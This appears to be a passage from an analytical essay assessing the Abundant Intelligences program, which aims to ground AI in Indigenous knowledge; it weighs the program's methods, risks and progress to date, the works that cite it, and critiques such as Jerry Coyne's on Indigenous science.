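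Generosity, one part of abundance, favours sharing, which conflicts with withholding. Reciprocity offers a way to reconcile the two, if people share within relationships that carry obligations and withhold from those who accept no obligations. Lewis and colleagues expect "challenging discussions" about what may circulate even within the program.

### The trouble with formalizing

The authors' criticism of Western science creates a problem for their third step. They say that Indigenous knowledge, much of which is unwritten, keeps the complexity of lived experience, while Western science moves up a "ladder of abstraction" toward simple universal principles. Yet they plan to formalize Indigenous knowledge by identifying its key concepts and relationships and encoding them in machine-readable form, which is also abstraction.

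*Indigenous knowledges and kinship as a model for our future* (2024) gives the example of Muin and the Seven Bird Hunters, a story that follows the motions of the stars and also deals with biology, ethics and community. A programmer could record the stars' positions by season in a correct table, but it would leave out the lesson about how to behave and the reason for telling the story to a particular child. The same work holds that knowledge depends partly on who is learning it, which no single table can reproduce.

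A computer can store local knowledge such as an observation with a place and a date without losing much, but it is harder to store a duty or a rule about who may tell a story. Hawaii Business' *High Tech Meets Hawaiian Tradition* describes a map tool, created by several community organizations, that shows how sinkholes and their plants change over time. The tool uses images and observations from volunteers, and includes a tiny plant that elders consider important to the health of the area.

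Lewis and colleagues respond to the problem in three ways. They want participants to build trust through long contact before trying to combine their frameworks. Knowledge holders would help with the formalizing, then check and correct the resulting prototypes. The authors also promise communities control over how anyone uses the result.

Trust, checking and control each help, but none removes the difficulty. Trust makes people more willing to explain what they know. Checking catches errors, though reviewers notice a wrong statement more easily than a missing one. Control protects against theft and misuse, but a community could have complete control over a poor representation of its knowledge.

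A better defence follows from relational intelligence, although Lewis and colleagues do not make it. If intelligence lies in relations, the machine does not have to contain the knowledge. The soil adviser could store measurements and dates, and direct the grower to the right elder when a question involved ceremony or obligation. The elder, the grower and the software would form the intelligent system together. This would avoid most of the loss, but the software could be quite conventional, so it would be hard to say that anyone had rebuilt the foundations of AI.

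The authors say their most significant risk is that integrating Indigenous knowledge with computing may prove too difficult, or may not change AI research in the way they think necessary. They write that the gaps between the two kinds of knowledge "might be too wide to meaningfully bridge together". They also admit that relationships may be hard to maintain across so many communities and institutions, that Western intellectual property law fits Indigenous knowledge badly, and that many communities are sceptical about sharing what they know with universities and companies. To reduce this last risk, they plan cultural property agreements under which a community would keep its rights, benefit directly and share executive power over how others use its knowledge.

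### What would count as failure

Lewis and colleagues expect four benefits even if the results fall short: a network of relationships, more diverse people and ideas in AI research, more Indigenous people with training in AI, and experimental models for handling Indigenous data. They also say discovering the limits of integration would be worthwhile.

These would be real benefits, and training may matter more to a community than any prototype. But a program with nearly C$23 million would almost certainly create a network and train some people. The authors promise a "significant" increase in the number trained without giving a figure. They don't say how much of any benefit would count as success, or what result would lead them to abandon the thesis about epistemology.

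One can name such results for them. If Hawaiian growers found the soil adviser no more useful than an ordinary one, or stopped using it when the grant ended, the adviser would have failed as a tool for that community. If knowledge holders kept rejecting the formalized versions of what they had taught, the attempt to encode their knowledge would have failed, even if the software ran well.

The claim that Indigenous knowledge can improve AI in general needs to be tested by comparison. Researchers could build one system with a method from the program and another with a standard method, using the same data and computing power for both. If the two did equally well on tasks the communities chose, any advantage would have come from the data, and the new epistemology would have added nothing measurable. One failure to beat the standard method could be due to poor execution of a good idea, but repeated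 failures across several Pods would count heavily against the claim.

### Building or refusing

Lewis and colleagues cite Dan McQuillan's *Resisting AI* (2022) as a case for dismissing AI systems altogether, and connect it with calls for "decomputerization", a retreat from reliance on computing. They suggest that these critics share their goal of just and sustainable technology. That may be true, but a community deciding what to do next would get opposite recommendations from a campaign to stop building AI and a program to prototype it.

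Their main argument for building AI is that staying out "further feeds the power of the existing elites", because research carries on as before when nobody offers an alternative. Lewis told The Eastern Door that the team would fight for a place at the table, but would rather "create our own table, where we build this stuff ourselves". He acknowledged that not everybody agrees. He also told the New Frontiers in Research Fund that AI is arguably the first major technological revolution in the West that Indigenous peoples have the capacity to participate fully in shaping.

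Recent events give the argument some support. AI-generated dictionaries, histories and elders' teachings are already circulating online, and experts think they could be harming efforts to revive languages and cultures, according to CBC News' *Be wary of AI-generated content on Indigenous cultures, say experts* (2026). A community can't stop other people from using AI to imitate its culture by ignoring the technology. Some First Nations are turning to AI that their own communities curate and control. An essay in Policy Options (2026) similarly argues that the Métis must now help to shape a digital transformation "we didn't design".

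But this shows only that abstaining does not stop the industry, and building may not weaken it either. A team that rents a large company's servers or adapts its model becomes that company's customer. The article does not explain which parts of the table the program could make for itself, and chips and large pretrained models are beyond the program's budget.

Anishinaabe columnist Niigaan Sinclair (2026), in *AI poses threat to Indigenous culture, knowledge, creativity*, calls AI "basically theft" because it uses people's ideas and creations without their consent. This objection would not apply to a model trained only on what a community had chosen to give, but it would apply to one that started from a commercial model, which already contains other people's work.

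Lewis's premise that "AI is going to happen" is also open to challenge. *Resisting, Refusing, Reclaiming, Reimagining* (2025) argues that talk of inevitability makes people feel they have less power over technology than they do. But besides refusal, its taxonomy of ways to challenge AI includes reclaiming and reimagining, which are close to what the program is trying to do.

Refusal can work locally even if it cannot stop AI as a whole. A newsletter from Animikii reports that some American tribes have passed moratoriums on data centres, and that one very large centre can use as much electricity as 100,000 households. This energy use also matters for abundance. Lewis and colleagues discuss AI's environmental damage but set no limit on the energy or water their own systems may use, even though regeneration means leaving more than one takes.

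A community can build some things and refuse others, for instance by training a small model of its language while banning a data centre from its land. Control over data also implies a right to refuse. But the six steps don't include a decision by the community about whether to build anything. People who have spent years listening and imagining with a well-funded partner may find it awkward to stop when it is time to formalize.

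## What the program has done and how the article has been cited

The program's local Pods make most of the choices about what to build. Lewis and colleagues named four of them in the article and hoped for at least six.

### The four Pods

- **The Haudenosaunee-Niitsitapi Pod** works from a digital media laboratory at the University of Lethbridge in Alberta and Western University in Ontario. Its members set out to bring Niitsitapi (Blackfoot) and Haudenosaunee (Iroquois) stories into the way AI systems understand the world. They would then use those systems to animate virtual versions of culturally important places and events.
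- **The Ka Hawaiʻi Pae ʻĀina Pod**, at the University of Hawaiʻi West Oʻahu, took on the soil-care software and the landscape displays, which were to include surrounding screens and physical objects.
- **The Aotearoa Pod** works from Wellington, with Massey University as a co-host. Its members travel to marae, the communal spaces of Māori tribes, to hold intensive discussions called wānanga. They want AI that gives a fuller, Māori-centred picture of data on language, health and whakapapa (genealogical connection).
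- **The Wihanble S'a Pod**, at Bard College in New York State, works with Lakota communities. It set out to develop protocols for wearable and other AI devices through performance, sound and visual art, and to try out AI tools that collaborate with a human dreamer.

The Canadian and New Zealand Pods both planned to ask how "the underlying computational architectures might need to be reshaped", which is the part of the plan closest to the article's thesis. If a community's stories or customs led engineers to an architecture that outperformed the usual one, the case that AI has an epistemology problem would be much stronger. The work at Bard is the hardest to assess, because Lewis and colleagues don't say what would count as an unsuccessful collaboration between a machine and a dreamer.

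### From hiring to exhibitions

The program held its first residency at the Montalvo art centre in May and June 2023, within about three months of the grant's start. According to Abundant Intelligences' *Montalvo Residency Report*, participants aimed to produce future imaginaries, the shared visions the program uses to guide design.

When The Eastern Door interviewed Lewis, at least twenty months into the grant, the program was still hiring. The Concordia team had six people and planned to grow to ten, and the other Pods had made about a dozen hires. Lewis said scaling up was hard. He also said a common failing in research of this kind is to announce a collaboration with an Indigenous community "and then not actually do it".

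The program's list of partners is a rough check on that. It began with eight universities and 12 community organizations. Lewis and colleagues' older program website later listed 13 universities and research institutes and eight community-based organizations. If the two counts use the same categories, the program has gained universities and lost community partners, but the categories may differ.

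In November 2024, members toured New Zealand from north to south for the second annual meeting. Sapignoli and Hudson (2026) report in *Indigenous-led futures in Artificial Intelligence* that more than 60 people took part. The local partner group, Abundant Intelligences Aotearoa, lists a public event on 15 November about AI and Indigeneity, language, knowledge and power.

At a panel during the tour, Wiremu Doherty, who heads the Māori tertiary institution Te Whare Wānanga o Awanuiārangi, acknowledged that AI supports instant access to knowledge but objected that it often lacks regard for time and provenance, both critical values in the Māori world. Software can record provenance, including who supplied a piece of knowledge and on what terms, but regard for time is harder to specify.

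The Lethbridge Pod was the first to show its work to the public, in the exhibition *Abundant Memory, Relational Intelligence* at Hess Gallery from 17 October 2025 to 23 January 2026. Nine artists showed the results of two years of experiments: quillwork, painting, performance, sound works, game design, virtual environments and interactive technologies. They had worked with Elders, students and an advisory group of knowledge holders. Leroy Little Bear, whose comparison of the brain to a radio station appears in the article, co-leads the Pod.

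The Pod's original plan included virtual environments and, as its harder half, an AI system that would learn from Niitsitapi stories. Hess Gallery describes no such AI system. The gallery also says there are five Pods and calls this one the Niitsitapi Pod, so the original Canadian Pod may have split in two.

On 16 and 17 July 2026 the program and Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, hosted the second Indigenous AI Gathering. Mila's *Building on Year One* (2026) reports more than 45 speakers, over 230 people attending in person and over 600 watching online. Speakers repeatedly raised the need for Indigenous-owned infrastructure, which is missing from the article's plan.

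### Prototypes

The most concrete software in Mila's description of the gathering came from Indigenous Pathfinders in AI, a seven-week training program that ended there with a pitch day. One of the two winning teams made LandLens, which helps Indigenous nations assess proposed developments by making decades of data on cumulative impacts easier to consult. The other made an oral health assistant. Mila does not credit Abundant Intelligences with either project.

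Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster, supports the Aotearoa Pod, but its speech tools are not the program's work either. In 2020, three years before the program began, it won seven years of funding for a language platform. Sapignoli and Hudson report that 2,500 contributors recorded more than 200,000 phrases, or 300 hours of labelled speech, in one ten-day campaign. Te Hiku Media used its speech data to build an online transcription service and speech recognition for te reo Māori, the Māori language.

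That success depended on relationships that existed long before the software. The broadcaster had spent over 30 years producing programs and keeping an archive for its own community. The Pods also work from established laboratories, but the program has six years to build comparable trust in several countries at once.

None of these accounts mentions a working prototype or a technical AI paper from the program itself. In *Tikanga in Technology*, Whaanga, Hudson and Anderson (2025) discuss the program and Ātea in the same section. Ātea includes telepresence and an interactive experience, but the shared section doesn't establish that the program produced it.

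The schedule accounts for much of this.

| Grant years | Planned emphasis | Reported activity |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 to February 2025 | Integrations: combining knowledge frameworks | Residency, hiring, policies, the article, meeting in New Zealand |
| March 2025 to February 2027 | Imaginaries: visions and speculative designs | Lethbridge exhibition, gathering with Mila |
| March 2027 to February 2029 | Intelligences: technical work and prototypes | Still to come |

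Lewis and colleagues planned outputs like the exhibition for the middle years, so a shortage of prototypes in late 2026 is not yet a failure. The technical specifications and design guidelines that should come before the prototypes are a better sign of progress. Lewis and colleagues expect the imaginaries to lead from artworks, writings and designs to "high-level technical specs", and they plan to design prototypes using Indigenous-centred guidelines. If neither exists by March 2027, engineers will have to start the last phase without the foundation that the first four years were supposed to supply.

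A thin public record is also weaker evidence of inactivity for this program than for an ordinary laboratory, because a community that controls its knowledge may decide not to publish a system built on it. That decision would be consistent with the program's rules on data. But the third research question is about influencing AI researchers elsewhere, and they cannot learn from a system they never see.

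### Two citing works

Two works from July 2026 suggest how scholars use the article, but they are far too few to measure its influence. The field is also small. Sapignoli and Hudson cite a 2024 review by Perera and colleagues that found 53 peer-reviewed publications on Indigenous knowledge and AI from 2013 to 2023, only six of them Indigenous-led.

Four researchers in Bengaluru wrote the more technical of the two works, *Rethinking Indic AI from a Lens of Cultural Heritage Preservation* (Madva, Srivatsa and colleagues, 2026), a survey of language technology for the Indian subcontinent. It cites "Lewis et al. 2024", which is almost certainly this article because the wording is so close to the article's conclusion. The researchers cite it to support a research direction they call Culture Sensing, which would represent the worldviews of native communities in AI models, drawing on knowledge in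 several media as well as text.

They offer a diagnosis similar to that of Lewis and colleagues, saying that large language models tend to flatten different interpretations of the world into one because both the training data and the users who give feedback are unrepresentative. Some of their evidence is weak. They note that the Hindi and Kannada for "I own this house" translate literally as "this house is mine", and take this as a sign that speakers think in terms of identity rather than ownership. But English speakers use both sentences, so the grammar alone cannot establish a difference in worldview.

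Madva and colleagues illustrate Culture Sensing with two cases in which researchers use AI techniques to analyse lesser-known knowledge systems. Lewis and colleagues also want knowledge systems to change AI. The survey shows that the article has reached computer scientists, but it does not test any of the article's methods.

### The program beside similar projects

Sapignoli and Hudson discuss the program at more length, as one of several Indigenous-led initiatives. Their text dates the article sometimes to 2024 and sometimes to 2025, but their bibliography confirms that they mean this one. They also date the program's launch to 2024, a year after it happened.

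Sapignoli is a non-Indigenous scholar at the University of Milan. Hudson, an Indigenous scholar at the University of Waikato, helped write the CARE principles that the program follows and led Tikanga in Technology, a project whose team included Whaanga. He knows the field from working in it, but he is hardly a detached judge of it. Sapignoli did her fieldwork in New Zealand in 2022 and 2023, mostly before the program had done much. Their account of the program relies on documents, public events and Hudson's professional contacts, so it is better evidence of the program's aims than of its achievements.

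They distinguish four ways in which Indigenous people engage with AI:

- Utilising means using existing AI as it is, or rejecting it.
- Adapting means changing a system with Indigenous data, knowledge or rules so that it works better locally.
- Decolonizing means challenging who owns and governs AI, from the mines that supply its minerals to the cloud.
- Indigenizing means redesigning AI from the ground up around Indigenous worldviews.

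Sapignoli and Hudson present the program mainly as indigenizing, but they also group it with gatherings held in New Zealand in 2020 as speculative work on what intelligence is. People who met in a university room discussed AI's risks and benefits, while those who met to restore a carved post or drink kava asked where AI came from and whether any gods were associated with it. The setting may not have caused this difference, since there were only three gatherings, but the difference gives some support to the Aotearoa Pod's choice of marae over meeting rooms.

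The history of Tikanga in Technology is less encouraging for anyone who hopes to rebuild AI's foundations. The project ran from 2020 to 2025 and initially aimed to decolonize AI and find new relational approaches. Te Taka Keegan, who had earlier led the development of Google's Māori interface, tested how well AI models handled questions in te reo Māori and whether the team could make a Māori generative model. He concluded that building one from scratch would cost too much. The practical route was to adapt existing models and give them controlled access to Māori knowledge in Māori-governed repositories.

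Sapignoli and Hudson call this a pragmatic decision, and say that indigenizing technology came to mean asserting authority over as many parts of the AI chain as possible. Abundant Intelligences has more money, but far less than a company that trains leading models, so its engineers will probably face the same choice in 2027. If they also adapt commercial models, communities could still gain a lot, but the program would have a weaker claim to have rebuilt AI's foundations.

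Lewis and colleagues leave open how to limit AI's use of energy and water. Earth Friendly Computation, a proposal by the Native Hawaiian geneticist Keolu Fox and his collaborators, would do this with small, renewable-powered data centres on tribal land, under Indigenous governance. They base the idea on the ahupuaʻa, a Hawaiian system for managing resources from the uplands to the sea, in which people take only what the environment can sustain. Their plan is still only a proposal, and small data centres suit small language models better than large ones.

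Sapignoli and Hudson worry that institutions will celebrate Indigenous AI while leaving the infrastructure and its ownership largely unchanged. They add that funders often require Indigenous communities to fit their visions to outside frameworks. The program faces both risks because it depends on a government grant that its leaders won by promising to transform AI.

### Indigenous peoples as "alternatives"

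Sapignoli and Hudson also warn against casting Indigenous peoples "solely as alternatives to non-Indigenous technological paradigms". They think this makes Indigenous people seem fundamentally different and hides how they already use and shape AI. Their example is Angitū, a group that performed a haka about AI at New Zealand's national kapa haka festival in 2025. Its leader warned about AI's dangers, especially for children, and also said the group had composed part of the haka with ChatGPT and then refined it.

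Sapignoli and Hudson direct the warning at two earlier works. Williams and Shipley (2021) suggest that Indigenous epistemologies could move AI beyond utility and efficiency toward harmony and kinship, and Irwin and White (2019) argue that Indigenous philosophy can help the world leave an extractive economy behind. Sapignoli and Hudson then cite Lewis and colleagues with approval, among scholars who do more than seek representation in AI.

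The warning still fits some of the article. Lewis and colleagues contrast regeneration with extraction and relational sustainability with productivity, nearly always favoring the Indigenous term, and they look to technology for "concrete alternatives to the dominant mode". They do say that Indigenous people do not share a "monolithic" set of values. That answers a charge of treating all Indigenous peoples alike, but a writer can recognize differences among them and still present each as the opposite of the West.

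Two other statements in the article are a better defence. Lewis and colleagues count observing and testing as part of Indigenous knowledge, so the two traditions share a method. They also write that Indigenous people have adapted their knowledge systems to new science and technology for millennia, and that taking up AI would be the latest case. Angitū's haka fits this description well. Lewis and colleagues could rely more on these points and less on the contrast with the West without losing much of their argument.

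### A dispute over Indigenous science

Neither citing work disputes the article. The biologist Jerry Coyne sharply criticises related ideas in *Is indigenous science really science?* (2026), which targets an editorial and a letter in Science and a Perspective in Nature. He denies that Indigenous science and Western science are separate bodies of knowledge, let alone equal ones. He accepts that Indigenous people have learned much by trial and error, such as Polynesian navigation and the use of cinchona bark against fever. But in his view a folk belief becomes knowledge only when someone tests it by modern scientific methods, as Edward Jenner did with the observation that milkmaids who had caught cowpox did not get smallpox.

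Coyne cites a 2009 news report as evidence that folk remedies often fail such tests. The American government had spent ten years and $2.5 billion testing herbal and other alternative remedies, and almost none worked apart from ginger for nausea after chemotherapy. The trials show that popular remedies can fail controlled tests, but the remedies included glucosamine and shark cartilage, so they are a poor sample of what Indigenous communities have long practised in their own territories.

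The Science editorial challenges the program from the opposite direction. Its author, Running Horse Collin, a member of the Oglala Lakota, argues that there "cannot be an indigenous AI within the current AI framework", a line that Coyne quotes. She writes that AI models measure Indigenous concepts against Western ones, and that nobody can yet translate the language and context of Indigenous science into Western terms. Lakota science also requires research to begin with the ethical purpose of preserving life. Lewis and colleagues could agree with most of this, since they want to change the framework. But if she is right about translation, their plan to encode Indigenous knowledge in machine-readable form is premature.

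Coyne's demand for tests is easier for the program to meet. Researchers could compare Hawaiian soil practices with others on matched fields, and Lewis and colleagues would have no reason to refuse. The two sides would still disagree about the stories and ceremonies used to pass on the practices, because Coyne does not count those stories and ceremonies as science. A field trial also could not settle what the growers owe to the land.
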